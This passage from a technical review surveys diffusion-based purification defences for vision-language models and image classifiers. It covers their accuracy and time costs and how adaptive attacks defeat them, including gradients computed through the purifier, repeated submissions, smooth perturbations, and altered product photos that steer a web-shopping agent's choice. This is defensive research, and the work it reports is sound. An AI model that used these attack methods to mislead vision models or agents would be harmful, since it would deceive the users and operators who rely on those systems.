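The theorem also concerns the most frequent answer over many noisy copies, before any denoising. DiffCAP uses one noisy copy, denoises it and passes it to the VLM. The theorem does not cover whether the diffusion model will restore the right content. DiffCAP's good results at low noise levels must therefore have another explanation, such as the compression that Liu and Wei measured.

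Smoothing and diffusion can be combined to give a guarantee. Liu and Wei describe earlier work that places a diffusion denoiser in front of the classifier and applies smoothing to the whole system. The probabilities then describe answers after denoising, so a probability of 0.9 is realistic at moderate noise levels. On large pictures, the guarantee still covers only small attacks. With the same probabilities at t = 0.15, it would cover a change of about a quarter of a brightness level to every value in the picture.

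### DiffPure-VLM trains the model to tolerate noise

A purified picture still differs from the original, and the difference may make a VLM perform worse. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) found in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* that adding random noise to pictures made three VLMs perform worse. Their statistical analysis also suggested that DiffPure turns an attack into something similar to this noise. DiffPure-VLM therefore combines DiffPure with a VLM whose vision encoder has been fine-tuned on noisy pictures.

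The fine-tuning uses LoRA and changes only the vision encoder. It adds noise to 70% of the training pictures, with a standard deviation chosen at random between 0.01 and 0.15. The data are 4,467 general questions with detailed answers and 2,000 examples of safe responses to risky requests. Some of these requests come with unrelated pictures, because an attacker's may too. Training takes about three hours on one A100 GPU, far less than adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet would normally need.

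Wang and colleagues first tested the fine-tuned models on random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, without purification. The ability score comes from MM-Vet, a benchmark of varied questions about pictures, and the toxicity figure is the share of toxic replies to provocative text prompts.

| Model | Ability, clean | Ability, noisy | Toxic replies, clean | Toxic replies, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
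| InternVL2 | 59.9 | 54.4 | 50.5% | 57.2% |
| InternVL2, fine-tuned | 56.2 | 52.5 | 29.9% | 34.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 33.0 | 31.3 | 57.7% | 60.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5, fine-tuned | 30.3 | 29.8 | 43.6% | 42.3% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 26.7 | 24.0 | 34.8% | 44.1% |
| MiniGPT-4, fine-tuned | 26.9 | 27.3 | 16.0% | 16.5% |

Fine-tuning makes all three models less sensitive to noise, but only MiniGPT-4 becomes better at answering questions about noisy pictures. InternVL2 and LLaVA start from a lower score after fine-tuning and end up slightly below the original models. Toxic replies also become much rarer on clean pictures, so the safety examples probably account for much of that improvement.

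Liu and Wei's measurements suggest that DiffPure can damage the content of a picture, at least a small one, although Wang and colleagues say that it transforms the attack without doing so. The leftover changes may follow a bell curve, like random noise, and still include redrawn edges or missing strokes. Training on random noise would not prepare a model for those.

### CLIPure corrects the embedding

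CLIPure runs the attacked picture through CLIP's vision encoder and then adjusts the resulting embedding. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025) argue in *CLIPure* that clean and attacked pictures are easier to tell apart in CLIP's embedding space than in pixel space. They attacked 512 ImageNet pictures and used a diffusion model to estimate the probability of each clean and attacked version. The estimates for the two groups overlapped almost completely in pixel space, and the measured difference between them was several orders of magnitude larger in embedding space.

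They connect this to a formula that gives a lower limit on what they call purification risk. A larger difference reduces that limit, but this does not guarantee that the risk is smaller, so the evidence for the method comes from experiments.

Each step of CLIPure scales the image embedding to length 1, estimates how typical it is of clean pictures, and moves it in the direction that raises this estimate. After several steps, CLIP compares the adjusted embedding with the class prompts as usual. Without the scaling, Zhang and colleagues could hardly get robust accuracy above 10% on ImageNet.

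CLIPure-Diff gets its estimate from part of DALL-E 2, an image generator that includes a diffusion model for CLIP embeddings. CLIPure-Cos uses no diffusion model. It measures how similar the embedding is to that of a prompt with no class name, "a photo of a.", and adds almost no time to ordinary classification. With u for the scaled image embedding, b for the scaled embedding of the blank prompt and η for the step size, one step is

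$$u\;\leftarrow\;u+\eta\,\big(b-\cos(u,b)\,u\big)$$

It is not obvious how this update corrects the attack, because each step only rescales the image embedding and adds a multiple of b. If the steps are small, the final score for each class is a multiple of its original score plus a term that increases with its prompt's similarity to the blank prompt. In the invented example of the dog photograph, the attack left "dog" at 0.22 and "cat" at 0.24. If both prompts are equally similar to the blank prompt, "cat" still scores higher after the update.

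Yet Fu and colleagues measured 80.1% accuracy with CLIPure on Caltech-101 under attack at 4/255, where undefended CLIP scored zero. Small corrections of this kind cannot plausibly explain this recovery. The steps may be large enough to overshoot, which could reverse the order of the classes, or the result may depend on details the formula omits.

CLIPure gives image captioning almost no protection. When LLaVA is attacked at 4/255, it scores 3.4 on COCO with CLIPure, which is hardly better than with no defence, and 116.9 with DiffCAP. Fu and colleagues attribute this to CLIPure correcting only CLIP's summary vector. That can be enough for zero-shot classification, but LLaVA's language model uses the patch vectors, which still carry the full effect of the attack.

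Extending CLIPure to patch vectors would not be straightforward. CLIP's training matched only the summary vector with text, so a patch vector's similarity to "a photo of a." has no clear meaning. DiffPure and DiffCAP avoid this problem because they clean the pixels before the encoder computes any vectors.

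## What purification costs in accuracy and time

Purification can make a VLM less accurate on ordinary pictures, even though it leaves the model's weights alone, because the VLM receives the purifier's version of each picture instead of the original. Fu and colleagues, who developed DiffCAP, say that purification preserves performance on these pictures because the weights don't change, but the loss ranges from almost nothing for recognising objects to nearly half of a model's accuracy for reading text. Purification also takes from about a second to several minutes of computing for every picture the system processes.

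### Clean scores with a purifier in place

The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters on unaltered images. DiffPure used t = 0.075, its usual setting for small images.

| Task | No purifier | DiffPure | DiffCAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions (COCO, CIDEr) | 115.5 | 106.5 | 120.4 |
| Captions (Flickr30k, CIDEr) | 77.5 | 65.5 | 75.0 |
| General questions (VQAv2) | 74.5% | 67.3% | 70.3% |
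| Questions about text in pictures (TextVQA) | 37.1% | 20.9% | 28.3% |

With DiffPure, LLaVA loses 8% of its caption score on COCO and 44% of its accuracy on TextVQA. With DiffCAP, which adds less noise, it still loses 24% of its TextVQA accuracy. These TextVQA losses are about as large as those from adversarial fine-tuning at 4/255, where LLaVA scored 20.7% with TeCoA and 27.6% with FARE. OpenFlamingo's TextVQA accuracy also falls, from 23.8% to 13.6% with DiffPure and 18.6% with DiffCAP.

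DiffCAP's score of 120.4 on COCO may not be comparable with the lower score given for the undefended model, which also appears in *Robust CLIP* and may come from different pictures. Fu and colleagues also ran a smaller test on 100 pictures per dataset, where LLaVA scored 125.9 on COCO without DiffCAP and 122.2 with it. On TextVQA, its score fell 11.8 points, from 36.9% to 25.1%, much more than the average drop of 3.3 they report across two models and four datasets.

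Purification hardly reduces a model's ability to recognise whether an object is present. On the three versions of POPE, DiffCAP raised the F1 score of a larger LLaVA by 0.5 to 1.3 points, whereas FARE lowered the smaller model's score by about eight points.

Purification moderately reduces the accuracy of ordinary classifiers. In a comparison by Zhang and colleagues, DiffPure lowers a classifier's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.5% to 71.2%. The loss grows as purification adds more noise, which is set by t. On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues measured 91.0% accuracy at t = 0.075 and 89.0% at t = 0.1, compared with the 94.8% that Zhang and colleagues report for an undefended classifier.

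CLIPure, which does not change the pixels, is the exception and largely preserves clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues tested its simpler version with 13 encoders, and clean ImageNet accuracy changed by −0.4 to +1.4 points. LLaVA also keeps nearly all its clean scores with CLIPure, but its captions gain little protection from attacks.

### Why small text suffers most

Averaging over many pixels recovers large shapes from the noise, but the crossbar that distinguishes a small "e" from a "c" may cover only four pixels. Averaging over four pixels only halves the noise, from 33 brightness levels at t = 0.075 to more than 16. If the lettering is 40 levels darker than its background, the crossbar is hard to distinguish from random noise.

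The diffusion model fills in plausible detail where the noise has hidden the original. A dog is still recognisable if its fur changes slightly, but changing a stroke can turn one letter into another, and a single wrong character makes a price or telephone number wrong. Fu and colleagues likewise attribute the weak TextVQA results to purifiers smoothing or distorting fine detail.

They measured picture quality by attacking COCO pictures at 4/255, purifying them and comparing the results with the clean originals. The figures for LLaVA correspond to a typical error of about 14 brightness levels per pixel value with DiffPure and 8 with DiffCAP, whereas the attack had changed each value by at most 4. The purifier's changes can therefore matter more than the attack's noise when a model reads small print.

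### Shrinking the picture or cutting it into tiles

LLaVA read text in images poorly even without purification, partly because the version in these tests uses 224 × 224 pixel images. Newer VLMs take images at or near their full size, so purification can remove more detail. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested purifiers on images given to Qwen3-VL-8B, an open VLM from Alibaba. The model answered TextVQA questions about photographs and acted as a shopping agent, choosing one of five products on a 960 × 540 pixel web page.

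The main purifier is Divide-and-Conquer (DC), an earlier method designed for image classifiers. It adds noise at t = 0.4 to the 15% of the image where the vision encoder responds most strongly, and at t = 0.2 elsewhere. On the usual noise schedule, that is noise of about 259 and 92 brightness levels, far more than DiffPure adds to ordinary photographs.

The diffusion model accepts only 256 × 256 pixel images, so DC normally shrinks the whole input to that size, as DiffPure-VLM does. This leaves a web page with about one-eighth of its pixels and reduces its width by a factor of 3.75, so a letter 8 pixels wide shrinks to about 2. Shrinking and purifying the photographs lowered the agent's TextVQA accuracy by 35.7 points.

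Lin and colleagues therefore cut each picture into overlapping tiles of 256 × 256 pixels, purified each tile at full size and blended the overlaps. A web page needs 15 tiles, five across and three down. The table gives the drop in accuracy on unattacked TextVQA images for the 250 questions used to choose the settings and for a separate set. Negative values mean that accuracy rose slightly.

| Purifier | Input | Rule for combining purified copies | Clean cost, first set | Clean cost, separate set |
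|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC, 4 steps | Shrunk | Vote over 8 | 35.7 | 41.5 |
| DC, 200 steps | Tiles | Average score of 4 | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| DC, 4 steps | Tiles | Average score of 4 | 10.8 | not reported |
| DC, 4 steps | Tiles | Vote over 20 | 4.0 | 5.9 |
| SSNI | Tiles | Vote over 10 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| DiffCAP | Tiles | Vote over 8 | −0.8 | −0.1 |

SSNI is a purifier that estimates a suitable noise level for each input, here for each tile. DiffCAP barely reduces performance on clean inputs in this test, although it lowered LLaVA's by 8.8 points in another test. Full-size tiles, voting and the different VLM may all have helped. However, DiffCAP gave the shopping agent much less protection than DC did.

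Tiling has its own risk, since a tile's edge can split a word and the diffusion model then restores the two parts separately. The layout made a modest difference. The four-step version of DC lowered the TextVQA score by 3.1 to 7.5 points with other overlaps or without blending.

DC did worse on a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Shrinking lowered its TextVQA accuracy by 58.8 points, 32.3 more than tiling, so DC still lowered accuracy by about 26.5 points at full resolution. The result confirms, as Lin and colleagues say, that shrinking does serious harm. It also means that the 4.0-point loss on Qwen3-VL-8B does not carry over to other VLMs, even closely related ones. The gentler purifiers did better on the second model, where SSNI lowered accuracy by 2.1 points and DiffCAP by 0.1.

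On the web pages, where the agent mostly has to recognise products, shrinking lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy by 16.5 points and tiling lowered it by 3.0. With only 200 pages, the 3.0-point drop is compatible with no loss. Here too, more noise led to a larger loss. When the same noise level covered the whole page, accuracy on clean pages fell by 1.0 point at t = 0.1, 4.0 at t = 0.2, 7.0 at t = 0.3 and 15.5 at t = 0.4.

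### Combining several purified copies

Purification is random, so four purified copies of one photograph can lead to four different answers. The clean cost depends on what the system does with them. Lin and colleagues compare three rules:

- **Averaging the scores.** The evaluator marks the answer for each copy separately and averages the marks. This estimates how an agent would do with a single copy, so extra copies make the estimate more precise without making the agent more accurate.
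- **Voting.** The agent answers once per copy and returns the most common answer.
- **Averaging the model's preferences.** On the web pages, the VLM gives each product number a numerical score. The agent averages these scores over the copies and picks the product with the highest.

The same four-step purifier lowers TextVQA accuracy by 10.8 points under the first rule and by 4.0 points with a vote over 20 copies. An agent that purifies each photograph once should therefore lose about 11 points.

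Voting works when the correct answer is the most likely one. If the model answers correctly on each copy 60% of the time and gives the same wrong answer otherwise, a majority vote is correct 68% of the time with five copies and 83% with 21. Voting probably works better against reading errors, because they tend to differ between copies. If one copy turns "BAKERY" into "BAKELY" and another into "BAKERV", the correct reading can win with fewer than half the votes.

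Voting over purified copies makes the agent less accurate when purification usually produces the same error, as can happen when the noise erases a letter in most copies. If each copy has a 40% chance of giving the correct answer and a 60% chance of giving one particular wrong answer, a vote over 21 copies is correct only 17% of the time.

The four-step purifier takes 1.41 seconds per copy of a TextVQA photograph, so 20 copies take about 28 seconds, and the VLM must then answer the question 20 times. Using 20 copies instead of one adds about 27 seconds of purification and reduces the accuracy lost on clean images by 6.8 points. With enough processors, purifying the copies in parallel could shorten the wait, but the total computation would stay the same.

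### The loss falls on the part that decides the answer

The agent's choice on a web page depends almost entirely on the photograph of the requested product. When Lin and colleagues blanked out that photograph, the agent's accuracy fell to 21.0%, about the same as guessing among five products. When they blanked out another product's photograph instead, accuracy was 93.5%.

They then purified only part of each input. On 400 web pages, purifying only the product photographs reduced clean accuracy about as much as purifying everything (1.05 times the loss). Purifying everything except the photographs reduced it by 0.8 points, which is within the margin of error. On 150 TextVQA pictures, purifying only the tiles with text caused 1.13 times the loss of purifying every tile, which is also no clear difference. Purifying only the other tiles caused no measurable loss.

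Purification can reduce accuracy even when it leaves most of the picture intact, because the model's answer depends on only a small part of it. The purifier can redraw the sky or the page header without affecting the answer, but damage to the product or word the question asks about affects it directly. Average picture quality is a poor indicator of this damage, since a price tag may cover less than 1% of the pixels.

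A purifier could save time by skipping the background, because the five product photographs cover only about 30% of the page, but this would not avoid the loss of accuracy. The system would also need to know in advance which parts of the page an attacker could have altered.

### How long purification takes

Nie and colleagues found that DiffPure took 5.6 seconds per ImageNet image at t = 0.05, 11.1 seconds at t = 0.1 and 17.1 seconds at t = 0.15, the setting they used for their main ImageNet results. The classifier alone took 0.06 seconds. They concluded that DiffPure was unsuitable for real-time tasks.

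Newer hardware and fewer steps have reduced these times. Fu and colleagues measured about 2.3 seconds per COCO picture for DiffPure and 1.1 for DiffCAP. DiffCAP's repeated checks for when to stop add little time, since each noise increase and embedding comparison takes about 10 milliseconds. The two purifiers need similar amounts of GPU memory, 2.7 and 2.5 gigabytes.

How noticeable the delay from purification is depends on how long the model itself takes to run. Zhang and colleagues found that DiffPure took more than 6,000 times as long as CLIP took to classify a small picture. The simpler version of CLIPure added only 14% to CLIP's time. A large VLM may need a second or more to write an answer, so a purifier that takes one second might roughly double the wait.

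The web-shop agent's total time also depends on how many copies it combines, so the last column shows the measured time per copy multiplied by the number of copies.

| Purifier | Clean cost, points | Seconds per copy | Copies | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC, 4 steps, shrunk | 16.5 | 0.29 | 4 | 1.2 |
| DC, 4 steps, tiles | 3.0 | 1.05 | 4 | 4.2 |
| DC, 200 steps, tiles | 3.0 | 45.57 | 4 | 182 |
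| SSNI, tiles | 2.5 | 12.35 | 10 | 124 |
| DiffCAP, tiles | 1.0 | 0.57 | 8 | 4.6 |

Cutting DC from 200 steps to four makes it 43 times faster with no measurable loss of clean accuracy on these pages. The same was true on TextVQA, where the 200-step version took 63.7 seconds per copy, so a vote over 20 copies would take more than 21 minutes per question. The slowest purifiers have no advantage in clean accuracy here. Shrinking the page saves only a few seconds and loses much more accuracy.

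### The cost of a million pictures

DiffCAP takes 1.1 seconds per picture, so purifying a million pictures would take about 306 GPU-hours, or nearly 13 days on one A100, a data-centre chip. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $600. Fu and colleagues timed one picture at a time, so processing pictures in batches might cost less. Voting over 20 copies of each picture costs far more. The four-step version of DC would need about 7,800 GPU-hours for a million TextVQA photographs, or almost $16,000 at the same price, not counting the VLM's extra answers.

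Adversarial fine-tuning requires extra computation only during training and adds nothing to the running time. Fu and colleagues describe the computation needed for training as massive but give no figure. FARE's two epochs on ImageNet take about 28 million image passes, each forward and backward through the encoder. Assuming one A100 runs 50 to 250 of these passes per second, the training would take 31 to 156 GPU-hours. DiffCAP would use the same amount of computing time to purify 100,000 to 500,000 images.

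An adversarially pretrained model has to process far more images before it saves computing time over purification. Delta-CLIP trained for about a week on 256 chips, or roughly 43,000 chip-hours. If each chip is counted as one A100, DiffCAP could purify about 140 million images in the same computing time.

These comparisons favour training for a busy service and purification for a small one. However, a developer who adopts an encoder that someone else has already hardened can skip the adversarial training. One purifier can serve several VLMs, whereas a developer has to repeat the fine-tuning for each different encoder and may have to retrain the VLM around a pretrained encoder.

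### Dependence on the diffusion model's training pictures

Most purifiers in these tests use a diffusion model trained on ImageNet photographs, and the test pictures are often similar. Lin and colleagues took the product photographs for their web shop from ImageNet, so the 3.0-point drop on clean images applies to the kind of picture the purifier was trained on. Real shops also include pictures of packaging with small print, where the drop could be larger.

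One comparison suggests that art is harder to restore than photographs. DiffPure lowered CLIP's clean accuracy from 87.9% to 81.0% on ImageNet-R's paintings and cartoons, but left it at about 83% on Caltech-101's everyday objects. DiffCAP lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points on each dataset. This fits the idea that purification harms unfamiliar pictures more when the diffusion model has to fill in more missing detail, though the two datasets also differ in their classes and difficulty.

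Line drawings do not clearly follow that pattern. Fu and colleagues tested ImageNet photographs and sketches only after attacking them at 4/255, so the results combine the purifier's damage with any remaining effect of the attack. Compared with clean pictures, CLIP's accuracy fell 16% on photographs and 14% on sketches with DiffPure, and about 10% on both with DiffCAP. On MNIST's handwritten digits, CLIP was more accurate on attacked and purified pictures (79.6%) than on the clean originals (75.2%). Those digits fill most of the picture, however, so this result is weak evidence about small handwriting on a form.

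Training a diffusion model on broader data does not necessarily make it a better purifier. Zhang and colleagues replaced DiffPure's usual network with the image-producing network from DALL-E 2, a generator trained on varied images from the web. CLIP's accuracy on clean ImageNet images fell from 74.9% without a purifier to 31.2%. They suggest that the network's architecture may produce slightly worse pictures, but DiffPure's usual ImageNet model has a closely related architecture and reduces accuracy far less. Resolution is another possible cause, because DALL-E 2 first generates 64 × 64 pixel pictures and then enlarges them with separate networks.

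For medical and satellite images, the only results covered here on accuracy without an attack are for CLIPure, which does not regenerate the pixels. On EuroSAT's satellite images, CLIP's accuracy was 62.6% without a defence, 63.3% with CLIPure's simpler version and 58.2% with the version that uses a diffusion model. The results on PCAM, a medical dataset, are again uninformative because CLIP does barely better than chance on it.

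None of the studies by Nie, Fu, Zhang and Lin and their colleagues reports clean accuracy for a pixel purifier on medical scans, satellite images or scanned documents. TextVQA is the closest substitute for documents, but its questions usually concern a few words on a sign or package, while a scanned page may contain hundreds of small words. Fu and colleagues suggest recalibrating DiffCAP's stopping threshold when medical or satellite examples are available. This changes how much noise DiffCAP adds, but the diffusion model would still have learned from everyday photographs and could smooth away small details such as a tumour or a letter.

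## Purification against attackers who know about it

Diffusion purification gives much less protection when the attacker optimises an image with the purifier in place. On CIFAR-10, estimates of DiffPure's robust accuracy at 8/255 fell from 71% in 2022 to about 46% by 2024. The estimate falls to 17% if the attacker can submit each image ten times. Far fewer tests cover VLMs, and the attacks they use differ too much to support a single estimate.

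### Why purification is hard to test

An attacker who knows about the purifier needs the gradient, which measures how each pixel of the submitted image affects the final answer through every denoising step. At t = 0.1, DiffPure takes 100 steps through a large network. Computing the exact gradient ordinarily means keeping the intermediate results of all 100 steps in memory, so evaluators have often used approximations. Some evaluators use the adjoint method, which reconstructs the steps with a numerical solver. Others run the purifier normally but compute the gradient as if it had returned the image unchanged. A poor approximation misdirects the attack and makes the purifier look stronger than it is.

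The gradient also varies from one purification to the next, because each uses new random noise. Evaluators reduce this variation by averaging over several purifications, which multiplies the computation. *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used 200 attack steps and averaged the gradient over 20 purifications at each step. With 100 denoising steps per purification, this takes 400,000 denoising steps for one small image, each computed forwards and then backwards.

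Randomness affects the scoring too. Suppose an altered image fools the classifier after a fraction p of purifications. A test that purifies it once will count it as robust with probability 1 − p. An attacker who can submit the image N times needs only one success, so the classifier gets every submission right with probability

$$(1-p)^N$$

Under a majority vote, the attacker has to fool the model on most of the purified copies. The table applies these three rules to invented values of p.

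| Chance of error per purification | One purification correct | All ten correct | Majority of 11 copies correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 60% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 80% | 11% | 99% |
| 60% | 40% | 0.01% | 25% |

One lucky purification in a test can therefore hide a weakness that a persistent attacker will find. The number of attempts a test should allow depends on the application. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) point out in *DiffBreak* that a login system can block someone after ten attempts, but a spammer can resend an image as often as they like. An altered picture on a popular web page is also purified again each time an AI agent visits, which gives the attacker another attempt.

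### Falling estimates for DiffPure

Four teams have re-evaluated DiffPure since Nie and colleagues introduced it. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) and the ADBM paper concentrated on the gradients. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) and DiffBreak (Kassis and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) changed the scoring as well. All the results below are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

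| Evaluation | Rule for counting an image as robust | DiffPure's robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues (2022) | One purification correct | 71.3% |
| Lee and Kim | One purification correct | 46.8% |
| Li and colleagues, ADBM | One purification correct | 45.8% |
| Wang and colleagues, DiffHammer | All ten correct | 22.7% |
| Kassis and colleagues, DiffBreak | One purification correct | 48.1% |
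| Kassis and colleagues, DiffBreak | All ten correct | 17.2% |
| Kassis and colleagues, DiffBreak | Majority of ten correct | 39.5% |

Better gradients explain most of the early fall in accuracy under attack. Lee and Kim attacked DiffPure with PGD, averaging over purifications. DiffPure kept 74.4% accuracy when they computed gradients with the adjoint method, as Nie and colleagues had, but 46.8% when they computed them directly through a denoising process. GDMP, a purifier that uses the input to guide the denoising, had scored 75.6% in a test that treated it as leaving the image unchanged, but scored 24.1% under the direct attack.

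Lee and Kim also found that AutoAttack was a weaker attack on DiffPure than PGD with averaged gradients. DiffPure kept 63.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, nearly 17 points more than under PGD. A good result under AutoAttack is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for a random purifier than for an adversarially trained classifier.

The ADBM attack lowered the estimate for DiffPure only slightly further, to 45.8%. The drop is between one and five points, because Lee and Kim report 46.8% for their earlier attack but Li and colleagues list it at 51.1%. Doubling the number of attack steps or purifications changed the ADBM result by less than half a point, so this kind of attack had probably reached its limit. DiffPure is well below several adversarially trained classifiers from 2020 to 2022, which keep about 65% at the same budget.

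Li and colleagues also tested a sampler that adds no fresh noise while denoising. Robust accuracy fell to 41.2% and clean accuracy rose from 90.5% to 93.5%. The fresh noise seems to contribute only a few points of robustness in this test, though DiffPure's starting noise was random in both versions.

The purifier ADBM addresses a mismatch in DiffPure. DiffPure uses an ordinary diffusion model, which learns to denoise clean images, but a purifier also has to denoise attacked images, which still differ from clean ones after moderate noise is added. ADBM trains the model to recover the clean image from a noised image that still contains an attack. On CIFAR-10, this raised robust accuracy by an average of 4.4 points over DiffPure.

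### When the attacker can try again

DiffHammer made repeated submission part of the test. Wang and colleagues also argue that averaging gradients over all purifications can mislead an attack, because the average mixes purifications the attack can exploit with ones it cannot. Their method concentrates on the vulnerable purifications and takes 10 to 30 iterations to be effective. The 22.7% for DiffHammer in the table is the figure Kassis and colleagues quote.

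Kassis and colleagues found errors in earlier programs for computing exact gradients. Rounding, for example, could sometimes make a program compute the gradient at slightly different noise levels from those the purifier had used. After correcting such errors, they measured 17.2% accuracy when the classifier had to be right on all ten purifications of an image. DiffPure scored 89.1% under the same rule on unaltered images, so the rule itself explains little of the low accuracy under attack. The majority-vote figure was higher, at 39.5%, so many attacked images fool the classifier on some purifications but not on most.

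The 48.1% for a single purification came from a ten-step attack, while the other two DiffBreak figures came from attacks of up to 100 steps. That probably explains why one purification appears to do better than a majority vote. With 256 test images, the margin of error on the higher figures is also about six points, so the differences between 45.8%, 46.8% and 48.1% mean little.

Results on larger images are similar. On ImageNet, with an attack budget of 4/255, DiffPure's accuracy was 12.1% with one classifier and 21.1% with another when the classifier had to be right on all eight purified versions of an image. Taking a majority vote over the eight raised accuracy to 29.7% and 32.8%, compared with about 77% on unaltered images.

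The two teams disagree about whether attacking purifiers requires special methods. Kassis and colleagues say that a standard attack with correct gradients is enough, and that methods such as DiffHammer can interfere with it. Their corrected version of DiffHammer beat the standard attack by only three images out of 256 when DiffPure used a majority vote. It did clearly worse on GDMP, leaving 25.4% accuracy against 16.8%. But when all ten DiffPure purifications of an image had to be classified correctly, DiffHammer lowered accuracy to 10.2%, against 17.2% for the standard attack. Kassis and colleagues attribute such differences to random variation, although 18 images out of 256 is more than chance would usually produce. DiffHammer may therefore still help an attacker who can try repeatedly.

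### Does the attack redirect the diffusion model?

The usual argument for purification is that a diffusion model returns a natural image, whatever the attacker did to the input. Kassis and colleagues argue that this assumes the diffusion model itself works correctly on attacked images. The diffusion model is also a neural network, and its output at every denoising step depends on the image it receives, so an attack computed through the purifier can steer these outputs towards an image that the classifier gets wrong.

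The theorem offered in support of this claim describes the attack as changing the diffusion model's effective parameters, although the actual weights never change. The attacker changes the input, which changes the purifier's path. The proof shows that the gradient of the classification loss passes through the whole path, so an attacker can influence every step. It does not show how large that influence is, or that the purified images look unnatural. A purifier could also return a natural image that the classifier misclassifies. The measured accuracies are stronger evidence against DiffPure than the theorem is.

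Kassis and colleagues also tested smooth changes that spread over neighbouring pixels. A measure of visual similarity, rather than a fixed limit per pixel value, keeps the altered image close to the original. Denoising removes less of these changes because they resemble the broad variation in natural images. Even with a majority vote over 128 copies, DiffPure kept only about 3% accuracy on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, with a vote over eight copies, it kept 0% with all three classifiers. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier kept only 0.8%, so this attack gives no reason to prefer adversarial training to purification.

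The same study retested MimicDiffusion, which generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide. The original paper had reported 92.7% robust accuracy, but its gradient calculation omitted the path through the guide. When the retest included that path, robust accuracy was 25.8% with a majority vote over 128 generated copies of each image, and only 2.7% of images were classified correctly on every copy.

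### TARO and the case for newer purifiers

Some newer purifiers have done better in tests that account for the defence. TARO replaces the single pass of noising and denoising with a series of small corrections. At each step, it denoises the current image from a high noise level and from a low one. The high-noise result u_c keeps the coarse structure and depends less on the attack, while the low-noise result u_f keeps more detail but may also keep part of the attack. TARO moves the image towards the target

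$$u_c+\gamma\,(u_f-u_c)$$

If γ is 1, the target is the low-noise result. The main CIFAR-10 tests of this two-level method used γ = 1.4, which exaggerates the detail missing from the coarse version. Another form of the method adds a noise level between the two.

Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, report up to 88.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 93.5% clean accuracy. However, the attack in that test used a one-step approximation of the gradient through the purification process. When they computed gradients through the whole process, the two-level version's accuracy was 71.1%, compared with 88.3% in the main test.

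The lower figure is the better estimate, but it comes from only 128 images, so its margin of error is about eight points either way. The fuller test also used AutoAttack, and Lee and Kim found PGD stronger against DiffPure, so a PGD attack with gradients through all of TARO's steps might lower the figure further. The main results combine 20 purified copies of each image, so the closest DiffBreak figure is DiffPure's 39.5% under a majority vote. Wesego and Rooshenas do not report how often at least one of several separate submissions succeeds.

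A variant of TARO adds a second network that has learned what attacks look like. It kept 87.5% accuracy in the fuller test and 90.1% under DiffBreak's smooth attack, which reduced the accuracy of a version of DiffPure to zero. The smooth attack needed so much computation that each of its three trials used only 64 images. The second network also needs examples of attacks for training, so this variant loses one of purification's advantages.

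TARO is also sensitive to its settings. Without a term that keeps the denoised versions consistent, raising γ from 1.5 to 3 lowered robust accuracy from 87.0% to 55.8%. The best γ depends on whether the attack limits the largest pixel change or the sum of squared changes, which a defender may not know in advance. Wesego and Rooshenas tested TARO only on image classifiers, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. On Imagenette, its robust accuracy was 72.3% at 8/255. They give no robustness guarantee and no results for VLMs.

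Wesego and Rooshenas re-evaluated CLIPure, the method that adjusts CLIP's embedding, and measured 0.0% robust accuracy for both versions on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The original evaluation had reported 91.1% for the simpler version and 88.0% for the version with a diffusion model. It treated each adjustment as a constant, although the adjustment depends on the submitted image, so the attack could not account for it.

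### DiffCAP's test with approximate gradients

Fu and colleagues tested DiffCAP on LLaVA and OpenFlamingo against attackers who know about it, using 100 images per dataset and a budget of 8/255. The largest loss they report for the attack that averages over several purifications was on TextVQA, where LLaVA's accuracy fell 15.2 points, from 36.9% without an attack or defence to 21.7% with both.

DiffCAP causes 11.8 points of that loss even on clean inputs, so the attack removes only another 3.4. A version of the attack without averaging does more damage to OpenFlamingo's caption scores with DiffCAP, which fall from 92.4 to 79.9 on COCO and from 62.7 to 50.6 on Flickr30k.

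These results are less impressive because the attack is probably not close to the strongest possible. It runs DiffCAP normally but computes gradients as if DiffCAP had left the image unchanged. In the ADBM comparison, DiffPure scored 81.4% on CIFAR-10 against an attack that used the same approximation, but 45.8% against a fuller attack. Fu and colleagues also averaged over at most three purifications per step, compared with 20 in the ADBM evaluation.

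DiffCAP's own results also suggest that the defence-aware attack was weak. On TextVQA, LLaVA with DiffCAP scored 22.7% under an attack that ignored the purifier and 24.3% under the version of the defence-aware attack without averaging. An attacker who knows about DiffCAP can still use the attack that ignores it, so they should do at least as well. The difference is small for 100 images, but it gives no sign that the defence-aware attack made good use of information about DiffCAP.

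Fu and colleagues suggest that DiffCAP's adaptive noise level makes the defence hard to get around, even for attackers who know about it. That may be true of attacks that use approximate gradients, but DiffPure proved less robust when it was attacked with more accurate ones, which is a reason to wait for a similar test of DiffCAP. Such a test takes more computation with a large VLM, because every attack step has to pass through both the purifier and the language model.

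### Larger losses for a shopping agent

Lin and colleagues found much larger losses with their web-shop agent. The attacker alters the photograph of one wrong product to make the agent choose it. The budget of 64/255 is large enough for people to see the change, but two annotators identified the altered products at least as accurately as the originals, so the correct choice remained clear.

The table compares attackers who do not know about the purifier with attackers who do. The intervals show the uncertainty from testing a limited number of pages. DC is the Divide-and-Conquer purifier, run here with four denoising steps.

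| Purifier | Pages | Accuracy, defence-unaware | Accuracy, defence-aware | 95% interval, defence-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC, usual noise | 60 | 87.5% | 57.5% | 45.0–70.0% |
| DC, more noise outside the mask | 60 | 89.2% | 80.8% | 70.8–90.0% |
| Same noise everywhere, t = 0.2 | 60 | 85.0% | 50.8% | 38.3–63.3% |
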